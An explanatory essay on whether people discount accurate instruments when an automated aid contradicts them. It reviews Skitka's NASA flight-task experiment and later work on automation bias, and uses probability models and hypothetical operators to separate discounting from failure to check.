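# The discounting hypothesis: do people devalue instruments when an automated aid disagrees?

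## Two explanations for following a wrong automated instruction

The discounting hypothesis is a proposed explanation for a well-documented error, in which a person follows a wrong automated system even though accurate instruments in front of them contradict it. It holds that the person takes in what the instrument shows but gives it too little weight because the competing source is automated. In *Automation*, the final report on a research agreement with NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka contrasted this hypothesis with a simpler explanation, that the person never properly checks the instrument. Most of the early cases came from aviation, since airliners by then relied on onboard computers for navigation, fuel planning and fault detection. The same question arises in nuclear control rooms, hospitals and anywhere else a machine gives advice when evidence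 against it is readily available.

### Readings and recommendations

An automated aid interprets data and reports a problem, a diagnosis or a recommended action. In a cockpit, for example, a flight management computer might flash a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommend shutting it down. An instrument, such as the engine temperature gauge next to that message, only shows a reading, which the person has to interpret. To interpret the temperature, the pilot has to compare it with what is normal for that engine.

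Skitka calls the gauges "traditional" or "non-automated", but a modern gauge is a machine too. A sensor measures the temperature, electronics convert the signal and software draws the needle. In Skitka's flight-task experiment, the same program drew both the gauges and the aid's messages on one 14-inch monitor. The gauges differed from the aid in that they gave readings rather than recommendations. This matters for the hypothesis because people who side with the aid could be responding to a message because a computer produced it, or only because it gives them something definite to do.

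A source's reliability is easy to confuse with its salience. Reliability is the proportion of the time the source is right, and salience is how strongly it draws attention, through position, brightness, sound, wording or ease of access. A red message that flashes at eye level with a chime is more salient than a needle moving slowly towards the edge of a small dial, but the message may be wrong more often.

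People who work with an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter clearly shows a departure from the flight plan. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid although other available information contradicts it. The standard cockpit example, which the paper also describes, is a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

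Automation bias is the tendency to make these errors when an automated aid is present. Definitions differ on whether they include a cause. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of recent studies, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations and names no cause. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, included one. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes them as saying that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut). If the term means that, the failure-to-check explanation is nearly true by definition, which leaves little to test. Defining automation bias as the tendency to make the errors, whatever their cause, keeps the question open.

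### The flight-task experiment

Skitka's report covers five experiments. The first tested only whether people with an aid miss events that people without one catch. Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, half with an aid and half without. Each sat alone in a cubicle and completed eight trials on a simulation, developed by NASA Ames, of the tracking and monitoring work in an airline cockpit.

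The screen had four quadrants. At the top right, the participant used a joystick to keep a moving circular target centred on the symbol for their own aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most attention. At the bottom right, a pink square travelled across a map, and whenever it passed a red or blue triangle, the participant pressed a button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. The gauges were at the bottom left. Their indicators moved continuously but mostly stayed in the normal range. When one entered a red zone, the participant had ten seconds to press that gauge's button. When three went red together, the correct response was to press a single reset button. The top left quadrant showed the aid's messages, which announced each event and recommended a response.

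The eight trials lasted a little over an hour and contained 100 events, an average of one every 40 seconds. These were 22 map points, 22 three-gauge resets and 56 single-gauge alarms. For the aided group, the aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not.

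The experimenter warned the aided group that the aid was not completely reliable, that it could miss events or give faulty information about them, and that all their other instruments were 100% accurate. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published version of the experiment, adds that the unaided group was also told its instruments were 100% accurate. All participants had two five-minute practice trials, with feedback after each.

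| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | no instructions given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events on the same display, but participants with an aid missed about 41% of them, while those without one missed 3%. The 3% miss rate shows that students with ten minutes of practice could read the gauges and the map. Something about having the aid made participants worse at noticing events they could otherwise notice almost every time.

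Participants with the aid still did better overall. On average, they gave about eleven more correct responses to the ordinary events, which outweighed the two or so additional misses and the four or so wrong instructions they obeyed. Skitka found no sign that the aid made the work easier. Tracking was no better with the aid than without it, and the two groups rated the task as equally difficult.

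Commission errors have no such comparison group, because people without the aid receive no wrong instructions to follow. Skitka treats the figure of 3.92 out of six as a baseline description, and it is high. Only one of the 39 participants in this analysis followed no wrong instructions, while nine followed all six and another nine followed five. The figure does not measure how many of the same students would have obeyed an equally wrong instruction from a human co-pilot or a printed card. Skitka's claim that the aid itself causes the errors is therefore well supported for omissions, where she is careful to say "at least", but it is an assumption for commissions.

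After the last trial, the participants estimated on average that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been correct. The true figure was 94% for each. All 40 aided participants correctly recalled that the gauges and other indicators were accurate. Three of them also recalled the aid as 100% reliable, but when Skitka asked for percentages, those three estimated that it had made some mistakes.

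The results are hard to reconcile. Participants on average underestimated the aid's reliability, whereas the usual explanation for following a faulty machine is that people overestimate it. They also didn't need an accurate estimate to act correctly. If a gauge is never wrong, an aid that contradicts it must be wrong on that occasion, whether the aid is right 82% or 99% of the time. Following the gauge whenever the two disagreed would have given a perfect score on all six wrong instructions, but the average participant failed to do this about two times in three.

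### Two slips in the report

Anyone who goes to Skitka's report for these results will meet two statements that do not fit its own data.

Skitka writes that aided participants had "only a 65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which is an accuracy of 59%. Her other totals confirm the lower figure, since 83.03 correct responses on ordinary events, 3.56 on unannounced events and 2.08 wrong instructions resisted add up to 88.67, exactly the overall score she reports. The 65% is probably the commission rate in the wrong place, because participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. The published version, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999), seems to have corrected this. Aviation Today gives its figures as 41% errors on unannounced events with the aid, 3% without it, and 65%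 for wrong instructions followed. The error remains in the abstract that accompanies the catalogue record of *Automation*.

The other slip is worse because it reverses a finding. Skitka correlated each participant's errors with their answers to the questionnaire. She writes that the participants who felt the aid was most reliable were the least likely to make errors of either kind, and she calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". But on the questionnaire, participants had estimated the percentage of events on which the aid went wrong, so a high number means low perceived reliability. In her table, this estimate correlates negatively with both omission errors (−.35) and commission errors (−.44), which means that participants who thought the aid was more reliable tended to make more errors of both kinds.

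The contradiction disappears when one reads the correlations with the right sign. Participants who believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy made more commission errors (a correlation of .59), as did those who felt more strongly that it allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map (.66). On all the measures, people who relied more on the aid made more errors. The participants as a group underrated the aid, but those who rated it higher followed it more often when it was wrong. These two findings are compatible, although Skitka's framing of the puzzle included only the first.

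### Failure to check, or discounting

Skitka offers two explanations for following a wrong automated instruction, and her definition of a commission error contains both. She writes that people commit this error when they follow an automated directive "at the expense of verifying it" against other information, or "in spite of contradicting indications" from other sources.

Failure to check means acting on the aid without consulting the other sources. Skitka calls this "short-circuited analysis". The participant sees the message and presses the button without reading the gauge that would have shown the instruction was wrong. On this account, commission and omission errors are the same lapse in two settings, because in both the person relies on the aid to do the monitoring. "People like to take short cuts," Skitka told Aviation Today. Participants in this experiment had a decent reason to take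 one, since the aid was right in 88 of its 94 announcements and they also had to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick.

Discounting means registering the reading but letting it influence one's judgement less than its reliability warrants, because the competing source is automated. The participant sees that the gauge is normal and that the aid reports a problem, and sides with the aid. Skitka points out that commission errors would then differ in kind from omission errors, because the aid would be changing how people interpret a reading, whereas an omission only requires that they overlook one. Discounting would also be much harder to excuse, since saving effort can justify not looking at a gauge that is always right, but not overruling it after looking.

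Other writers make nearly the same distinction. Dzindolet and colleagues describe automation bias as a matter of degree. At the extreme, people adopt the aid's decision at once; in milder cases they give it too much weight in making their own. They illustrate the milder form with a 1994 flight-planning study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which pilots who received a poor route from an aid explored alternatives less than pilots who received none. But that finding is about how much people searched, so it fits failure to check at least as well, and it shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. Jovchevski and colleagues separate them more sharply. They call automation bias "weak" when people follow the aid without consulting the evidence against it, and "strong" when people know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and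 the strong form as undue deference to a machine.

If people follow a wrong instruction because they don't check the gauge, a designer can move the gauge next to the message, make it brighter, or require a glance before the button works. But if they check the gauge and follow the instruction anyway, better placement will do little, and the remedy has to change what they believe about the two sources.

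The flight-task experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a student who never glanced at the gauge and a student who read it correctly but overruled it would press the same button. The program recorded a commission error whenever a participant's response matched the wrong instruction. It did not record where participants looked, and nobody asked them afterwards what the gauge had been showing when they obeyed.

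The data contain some indirect clues, but none settles the question. Participants with the aid noticed 59% of the events that it failed to announce, so they were clearly not ignoring the gauges and the map. Yet they resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions. If they looked equally often in both situations, the gap would suggest that some of them saw the contradicting gauge and followed the aid anyway, as discounting predicts. But there is little reason to assume they did. A gauge in the red stayed there for ten seconds, which gave participants time to come across it, whereas they could obey an instruction as soon as it appeared. The scoring also differed. Any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it, while resisting a wrong instruction meant not doing what the aid recommended.

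The questionnaire also does little to distinguish the two explanations. Off-loading responsibility seems to describe people who have stopped checking, and believing that the aid makes one more accurate seems closer to discounting, but both beliefs were associated with more commission errors, by similar amounts. A low opinion of the aid was associated with fewer errors, but this is also hard to interpret because participants gave their opinions at the end. A student who checks the gauges will catch the aid's mistakes and later report many of them. A student who never checks will not know that the mistakes happened, and one who discounts the gauges may see every disagreement, attribute it to the gauge, and also report few. Both groups claimed equal effort, but this is weak evidence because the questions were about trying to respond faster and track better, not about verifying what the aid announced.

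Dzindolet and colleagues set out three reasons that Mosier and Skitka had earlier proposed for the misuse of automation: people avoid mental effort, they treat the computer as an authority, and they share responsibility with it as they would with a teammate. Avoiding effort and sharing responsibility both lead fairly directly to not checking the instrument. Treating the computer as an authority could fit either explanation, since a person who regards it as the expert may see no point in looking at a gauge, or may look and trust the computer over the gauge. Finding out why people rely on an aid would therefore not, by itself, show whether they had read the instrument first.

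To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to be sure that the participant knows the instrument reading. Skitka therefore replaced the simulator with a written description of the conflict, which stated what the computer recommended, what the gauges showed and how often each was right. If a participant still preferred the computer, it could not be because they had failed to check the gauges.

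## What discounting is and what only resembles it

If the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 80%, a sensible person sides with the computer without devaluing the gauges, so a preference for the computer in a written conflict of this kind would not by itself be discounting. Skitka defines discounting only in words, which leaves open how much the gauges should have counted. For a simple conflict between two sources, probability theory gives an exact answer, which makes it easier to tell discounting from other reasons for following a computer that is wrong.

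### Discounting as a weight

Suppose an aid reports that a cooling pump has failed, while a flow gauge shows it running normally. Call the aid's reliability a and the gauge's reliability g. Assume that they err independently, that each is equally reliable whether or not the pump has failed, and that the pump was as likely to have failed as to be working before either reported.

A source's odds of being right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An aid that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and a gauge that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. When the two contradict each other, the odds that the aid is right are its own odds divided by the gauge's. Here that gives 4 to 9, or a 31% chance.

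Natural logarithms turn the division into a subtraction, so that each source contributes an amount of evidence and the larger amount wins. A neutral person, who gives both sources the weight their reliability warrants, follows the aid when

ln(a / (1 − a)) > ln(g / (1 − g))

A discounter multiplies the gauge's side by a weight w that is below 1, and follows the aid when

ln(a / (1 − a)) > w × ln(g / (1 − g))

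The amounts are 1.39 for the 80% aid and 2.20 for the 90% gauge, so the neutral person follows the gauge. The discounter follows the aid only if w is below about 0.63. At a weight of 0.63, the discounter treats the 90% gauge as if it were right 80% of the time. At 0.5, the discounter treats it as a 75% gauge, and at zero, as a coin toss.

A person can therefore discount without making a mistake. Someone with a weight of 0.8 undervalues the gauge but still follows it, because 0.8 × 2.20 is 1.76, which is more than 1.39. The discount needed to produce an error grows with the gap in accuracy between the sources. If the gauge is right 99% of the time and the aid 80%, only a weight below 0.30 produces an error.

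In the flight-task experiment, the experimenter told participants that the gauges were 100% accurate. A source that is never wrong has infinite odds, and any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so a participant who fully believed this would follow the gauges at any weight above zero. Discounting could explain the errors only if participants thought the gauges might sometimes be wrong. On average, participants estimated that the aid's instructions were about 82% reliable. Someone who shared that estimate and thought the gauges were 99% reliable would obey the aid only if they gave the gauges a weight below 0.33. That is a very heavy discount, and failure to check the gauges explains the same errors without any discounting.

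The formula cannot distinguish discounting the gauge from overweighting the aid or overestimating its accuracy. A single choice shows only the relative weight of the two sources, so giving the gauge 0.63 of its proper weight looks the same as giving the aid about 1.6 times its proper weight. Someone who mistakenly believes that the 80% aid is right 95% of the time will also follow it, even while giving the gauge full weight. Correcting that belief would correct the choice, whereas a discounter knows the right figures and still follows the aid.

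The definition of discounting also depends on the reason for a low weight, which the formula doesn't include. Some people distrust gauges no matter what contradicts them. A low weight counts as discounting only if the person gives it because the competing source is automated. The same person would have to give the same gauge more weight against, say, a colleague who was also right 80% of the time.

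### Six operators and one wrong instruction

Six hypothetical operators each work alone in identical control rooms. The aid reports that the cooling pump has failed and recommends an emergency shutdown. The flow gauge, which takes one click to open, shows normal flow. The aid is right 80% of the time and the gauge 90%, and all six operators know this. This time the aid is wrong, and all six shut the plant down.

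| Operator | Opened the gauge | Flow they report seeing | Chance they give that the pump has failed | Why they shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | no | none | 80% | failure to check |
| Bruno | yes | cannot say | 80% | looking without seeing |
| Carol | yes | low | 97% | misreading in the aid's favour |
| Dev | yes | normal | 31% | preferring to act |
| Erik | yes | normal | 31% | handing over responsibility |
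| Fay | yes | normal | 57% | discounting, with a weight of 0.5 |

The percentages come from the formula, on the assumption that each operator reasons correctly apart from the one lapse. Only Fay is discounting. She knows what the gauge shows but gives that reading half the weight it deserves, so she concludes that the pump has probably failed.

Anna never opens the gauge. Her estimate of 80% is sound given what the aid reported, which is all she knows. Because she has not weighed the gauge at all, her shutdown is not evidence of how she treats gauge readings, even though an observer who saw only the shutdown could describe her with a weight of zero. Operators in her position are often busy with something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency, the slack monitoring of an automated system, to conditions in which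 manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

Bruno opens the gauge because the procedure requires it, and looks at the reading while thinking about something else. A minute later he cannot say what the reading was. A record of his clicks would look like a careful operator's. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compare this lapse with inattentional blindness, in which people miss what is in front of them because their attention is elsewhere.

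The working definitions combine what people opened with what they could report afterwards. Among people who followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, those who had not opened every reading needed to verify it had checked incompletely. Those who had opened all of them but could not report what they showed had looked without seeing. Those who had opened all of them and could report the contradiction had discounted the evidence.

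These definitions put Carol in the same group as Bruno, although her mistake is different. She looked at the gauge expecting low flow, because the aid had just reported a failed pump, and came away believing that the flow was low. She thinks the gauge confirms the aid, so she is more certain than anyone else in the table. Three participants in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues may have made the same kind of mistake. They recalled a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. They may equally have seen nothing and later recalled what the aid had led them to expect. It is hard to tell which happened by asking participants after they have made their decision.

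People can also see a figure correctly but misunderstand it. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the pilots are thought to have confused two approach modes. They apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, the setting "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. This was not a commission error, because no aid had given the pilots a wrong instruction, but it shows why an experimenter who wants to demonstrate discounting has to establish that people both saw and understood the reading.

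Dev understands the gauge and believes the pump is probably working, as it indicates. He shuts down because he is more afraid of missing a pump failure than of shutting down needlessly. Suppose a needless shutdown is a loss of one unit and a missed failure is a loss of ten. Shutting down then has an expected loss of 0.69, from the 69% chance that the pump is working, and carrying on has an expected loss of 3.1, from the 31% chance that it has failed. Dev is therefore right to shut down, even though he gives the gauge its full weight.

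Other people act because doing something feels better than doing nothing, whatever the consequences. Skitka saw that this could explain her earlier results, because the aid in the flight-task experiment always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something else. A participant who liked to act would have followed the aid whether or not it was a computer. Swapping the messages, so that the gauge indicates a failure and the aid reports that all is well, would distinguish Dev from Fay. Dev, who prefers to act, still shuts the plant down, while Fay, who believes the aid, keeps it running. Skitka made this swap in two of her scenario experiments and did find a preference for action.

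Erik also believes the gauge, but he obeys the aid because his company asks for a written justification whenever an operator overrules it, and nobody has ever been in trouble for obeying it. Jovchevski and colleagues give real cases. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend, were particularly reliable, but they preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute such deference to institutional incentives and do not count it as automation bias.

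Prahl (2018) makes a similar point about advice in *Mortal Versus Machine*, treating its use as a sign of trust only when the person has something to lose by using it. If an organisation punishes the adviser for a bad outcome and spares the person who took the advice, taking it involves no risk and reveals little about trust. An operator who hands over responsibility, thinking that monitoring the pump is the aid's job, may also never open the gauge, and then behaves exactly like Anna. The participants in the flight-task experiment who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" could have been like Anna or like Erik.

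Under Manzey and colleagues' working definition, Dev and Erik would count as discounters along with Fay, because all three knew that the reading contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. The definition excludes inattention, but it applies regardless of what people believed about the pump or why they acted. Those differences matter in practice, because telling operators how reliable the gauge is might help Fay but will do nothing for Erik until the company changes its rules on written justifications.

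### When a lower weight is correct

Fay is wrong because the aid and the gauge in her plant make mistakes independently. A weight below 1 can be right when their mistakes are not independent, as in many real systems.

Suppose three independent sensors measure the flow, and each is right 90% of the time. The gauge shows the reading from one of them. The aid reports whatever the majority of the three indicate. It is right whenever at least two of the sensors are right, which happens 97.2% of the time (72.9% for all three right, plus 24.3% for exactly two).

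The aid disagrees with the gauge only when the other two sensors outvote the gauge. This happens when the gauge is wrong and the other two are right (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%), or when the gauge is right and the other two are both wrong (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%). The aid therefore disagrees with the gauge 9% of the time, and it is right in 90% of those cases.

An operator who treated the aid and the gauge as independent would divide the aid's odds of about 34.7 to 1 by the gauge's 9 to 1, and give the aid only a 79% chance of being right. Setting the gauge at full weight against the aid's overall reliability counts the gauge twice, because the aid's output already takes that sensor's reading into account, and the reading was outvoted. To get the correct 90%, the operator has to give the gauge a weight of about 0.61.

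Both answers favour the aid, so double counting would do no harm in a simple choice between the two sources. It matters when the decision depends on how sure the operator is. If a shutdown is so expensive that an operator should be at least 85% sure before ordering one, an operator who counts the gauge twice will refuse to shut down when she should. A researcher who assumed independence would also calculate that the best operators in this plant were giving the gauge 0.61 of its proper weight, and could easily mistake this for discounting.

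Shared sensors can also push the correct weight above 1. Suppose instead that the aid relies only on the gauge's sensor, and that its software turns the signal into the wrong report 5% of the time. The sensor is right 90% of the time and the aid 86%. Every disagreement is then caused by a software error, so the aid is right only if the sensor is wrong, which happens in 10% of disagreements. Treating the sources as independent would give the aid a 41% chance of being right. The correct weight on the gauge is about 1.8, so an operator who gives it a weight of 1 relies on it too little.

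An operator may find it hard to tell which of these arrangements they face. Mosier points out that a cockpit display that looks simple can hide a complicated combination of functions and connections between systems. A pilot may know how often the aid is right without knowing which sensors it uses. In that case the most useful figure would be how often the aid has been right when it disagreed with this particular gauge, since that figure already reflects whatever the aid and the gauge have in common.

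Not looking at the gauge can also be correct, because checking takes time and attention. This reason has nothing to do with the gauge's weight. Suppose that 6% of the aid's instructions are wrong, roughly the proportion in the flight-task experiment, and that the gauge would always reveal the error. Checking is then worthwhile only if obeying a wrong instruction is more than about 17 times as bad as making a check. If it is only ten times as bad, the sensible policy is to obey without looking and accept that about one instruction in 17 will be wrong. Whether Skitka's students were sensible not to look depends on how much they minded losing the moving target for a second or two, compared with a wrong button press.

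People seem able to skip checks sensibly. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential for verifying the aid's diagnosis, while on average they still opened more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues call this an optimisation. But justifying skipped checks by the effort they save requires an estimate of how often the aid is wrong, and a person who never checks cannot notice if that rate rises.

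### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether failing to consult evidence is a fault depends on whether the evidence was accessible. Under their fairly demanding test, the person must have been able to recognise the contradiction with the best effort that someone in that role could make. If workload or poor design made checking unreasonably hard, they do not count the error as automation bias. They apply this test to Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system rather than from automation bias.

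If the evidence was accessible, Anna is a clear case of the weak form of automation bias because she did not consult it, and Fay is a clear case of the strong form because she overrode it. Bruno fits neither definition well. He tried to verify the instruction, which the weak form excludes, but he took in nothing that he could override. Carol took in a reading but did not understand it as contradicting the aid.

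The strong form also covers more than discounting. Jovchevski and colleagues use "attending" for everything from merely registering a reading to weighing it and reaching an independent judgement. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey's remark that there was little evidence on whether commission errors come from giving sources the wrong weight or from further neglect of evidence people had already looked at. Jovchevski and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, but only the first is discounting.

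They never explicitly rank the two forms. They accept that the negligence in the weak form can be a serious moral failure when lives are at stake. But they spend most of their argument on the strong form, where they find wrongs that negligence does not fully explain, and this leaves the impression that the strong form is worse.

One of these wrongs concerns autonomy. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-established warning signs, and judges that it is probably not benign. If the radiologist discharges the patient anyway because the system seems to have more authority, the radiologist acts against their own belief, and on a common philosophical account the action is not fully autonomous. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that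 this argument works only when the person is confident in their own judgement. For less confident people, they make the weaker argument that someone who keeps giving up correct judgements for incorrect outputs, without ever trusting the system less, has stopped revising their beliefs in response to evidence.

They also argue from duty. Organisations keep a human in the decision so that somebody weighs the reasons in each case and can answer for the result. A person who says that the evidence pointed the other way, but that the system has usually been right, has given a reason to trust the system but no reason that concerns the patient. They argue that this is not enough in high-stakes decisions. They think an error made through such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous machine that people had openly put in charge. They concede that this argument also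 applies, to some extent, to the weak form.

An anonymous reviewer objected to Jovchevski and colleagues that people who are unsure of their own judgement, and whose experience of the system has been good, may be acting rationally when they defer to it. Strong bias would then include only people who follow the system while confident that it is wrong, and the reviewer doubted that such people exist. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is the wrong test, because trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants. They describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig-economy workers. The officer thinks one such applicant is probably creditworthy, but without much confidence, and accepts the system's high-risk label because the system has generally been accurate. They say that if the label turns out to be wrong, the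 decision was biased even though the officer was unsure.

The loan officer example is convincing, but it does not fully answer the objection. The officer's mistake is to rely on the system's general record instead of its record for this kind of applicant. An operator in the plant with three sensors could make a much better case for deferring by pointing out that the aid is right nine times out of ten when it contradicts her gauge, because that record applies directly to the conflict she faces. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at tasks they cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. They have shown that a good overall record does not justify overriding contrary evidence, but not that a good record in disagreements would also fail to justify it.

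The main experimental example that Jovchevski and colleagues use has a related weakness. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, they replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches, about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, as strong automation bias.

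But this sorts the switches by how they turned out. A pathologist who had the same grounds for a helpful switch and a harmful one would be called reasonable in the first case and biased in the second. Even a person who weighs everything correctly will sometimes follow an aid that is wrong, and in the plant with three sensors this would happen in one disagreement out of ten. The total is more informative than the 38 cases. Only 43% of the 67 switches helped, so the pathologists would have done somewhat better on those estimates by keeping their own answers. This suggests that they gave the AI too much weight overall, but it cannot show which switches were unreasonable at the time.

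Failing to look could also be considered the worse fault. Fay looked at the gauge, compared it with the aid and came to the wrong conclusion. Anna did not open a reading that was one click away and bore on other people's safety. Many people would blame a driver who pulled out without looking more than one who looked and misjudged the speed of an approaching car. The opposite ranking, which Jovchevski and colleagues seem to favour, is most persuasive for someone like the radiologist, who reaches the right answer and then abandons it. It is less persuasive for someone who sincerely believes, after looking, that the aid is right.

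### "Advice discounting"

In research on advice, "discounting" usually means the opposite of what Skitka means by it. It refers to people's tendency to give advice less weight than its quality justifies because they prefer their own opinion. When the adviser is a machine, this tendency is a reason to expect people to rely on automation too little.

The usual method is to ask for an estimate, supply the advice and ask again. Prahl measures the use of advice by how far the person shifts from their first estimate towards the adviser's. If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110, they have moved a quarter of the way. They should have moved halfway if the adviser is as accurate as they are and the two make independent errors.

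Prahl compared human and automated advisers in three studies, the first on when people discount advice from automation. People were generally less happy with automated advice than with human advice, and they judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice. Both effects were stronger when the automated adviser had replaced a human one. Jovchevski and colleagues mention similar findings on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is demonstrably more accurate than human judgement.

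These results don't contradict the discounting hypothesis, because they concern a different comparison. Advice discounting is about how people weigh advice against their own opinion, while Skitka's hypothesis is about how they weigh an aid against an instrument. A person could show both tendencies. A pilot who thinks engine 2 sounds rough may discount the advice of a computer that indicates a fault in engine 1, because she trusts her ears more. If she had no opinion about the engines, she might still believe the computer over a more reliable gauge.

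The pathologists' results concern how people take advice. In the 38 harmful switches, the pathologists gave up their own estimates from the tissue sample in favor of the AI's, so they took advice too readily, which is the opposite of advice discounting. None of them had an instrument reading that contradicted the AI, so the results do not show how much weight they would have given one.

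## What a test of the hypothesis would have to show

Skitka took the idea of a written conflict from research on biased judgement, in which people read a short story and answer a question about it. In one story, Mrs. Crane and Mrs. Tees both reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mrs. Crane's flight left on time, while Mrs. Tees's was delayed and left three minutes before she got to the gate. Both miss their flights, with the same consequences, yet many readers think Mrs. Tees will feel worse. The readers know all the facts, so the difference must come from how they judge them. Skitka applied the same reasoning to a computer that disagrees with a set of gauges.

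### The argument from equal salience

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If people discount instruments because the competing source is automated, they will still prefer the aid when both sources are equally salient and they have registered what both report.
2. If people only fail to check instruments, the preference will vanish, because the story has done the checking for them.
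3. A written story can make the two sources equally salient and ensure that people register both.
4. So a preference for the computer in the story supports discounting, and no preference supports failure to check.

The prediction about failure to check is the safest part. But the story also prevents people from misreading an instrument or looking at it without taking in the reading. If the preference vanishes, that would count against discounting, but it wouldn't show which of these three lapses had caused the preference. Discounting and failure to check can also both be true, even of the same person. A pilot may rarely look at a gauge and also undervalue it when he does.

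The prediction about discounting depends on which reliabilities the experimenter chooses. By the weight formula, two equally reliable sources give the most sensitive comparison, because any weight below 1 then leads the person to follow the aid. Skitka's aircraft and car stories combined three reliabilities for the computer (90%, 80% and 50%) with the same three for the gauges. Only three of the nine combinations can reveal discounting. When both sources are right 90% of the time, or both 80%, any discount will show. When the computer is right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%, only a weight below about 0.63 will show. In the other six, a discounter and a neutral person make the same choice. For example, if both sources are right half the time, neither provides any evidence to discount.

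Skitka scored each choice as +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges and averaged all 18 choices (each combination came up twice, with different risks). If people ignore the risks and choose at random when the sources are tied, a neutral person averages zero and someone who gives the gauges a weight of 0.8 averages only 0.22. If a quarter of participants had that weight and the rest were neutral, the group average would be about 0.06. She found an overall average near zero, which is therefore weaker evidence against discounting than it seems. The choices between equally reliable sources are more informative.

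### What a written story leaves out

The two sources are not perfectly matched in the stories. The computer's message flashes in the aircraft story, a voice repeats it in the car story, and an alarm accompanies it in one version of the nuclear story. These cues are only described in text, and any effect they had would probably favour the computer, so they are more of a problem for a positive result than for a negative one.

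A bigger problem is that the stories interpret the gauges for the reader. A real gauge shows a temperature, but the aircraft story states that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The gauges therefore served as a second source of advice, and Skitka even checked that participants understood what they were "recommending". She describes discounting as a process in which the aid "biases how people interpret non-automated information", but these stories left nothing to interpret. A pilot who would have called a slightly high temperature normal because the computer had reported a fault in the other engine had no chance to do so. That would count as discounting by her description, although the stricter definition would class it as a misreading.

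Putting both sources on a page removes the effort of looking, as Skitka intended, but it also removes time pressure and workload. In the process-control simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, participants had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

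A high workload could make people discount a reading even after they have taken it in, because resolving a contradiction takes effort too. A busy operator who sees that the gauge disagrees with the computer may settle the matter with a rule such as "the computer is usually right". *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed aids to save mental resources for other tasks, but this does not show whether they save the effort of looking or of weighing what they see. If people discount a gauge to save the effort of weighing it, participants who read a story at leisure may show no discounting, although they would discount the same gauge in a cockpit. In that case, reducing the operator's workload might eliminate the discounting.

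### Reliability described and reliability experienced

Each of Skitka's questions states how often the computer and the gauges are right, whereas operators learn much of this by using them. Psychologists call a choice a decision from description when people read the probabilities, and a decision from experience when they have to learn them by observing outcomes. People often choose differently in the two situations.

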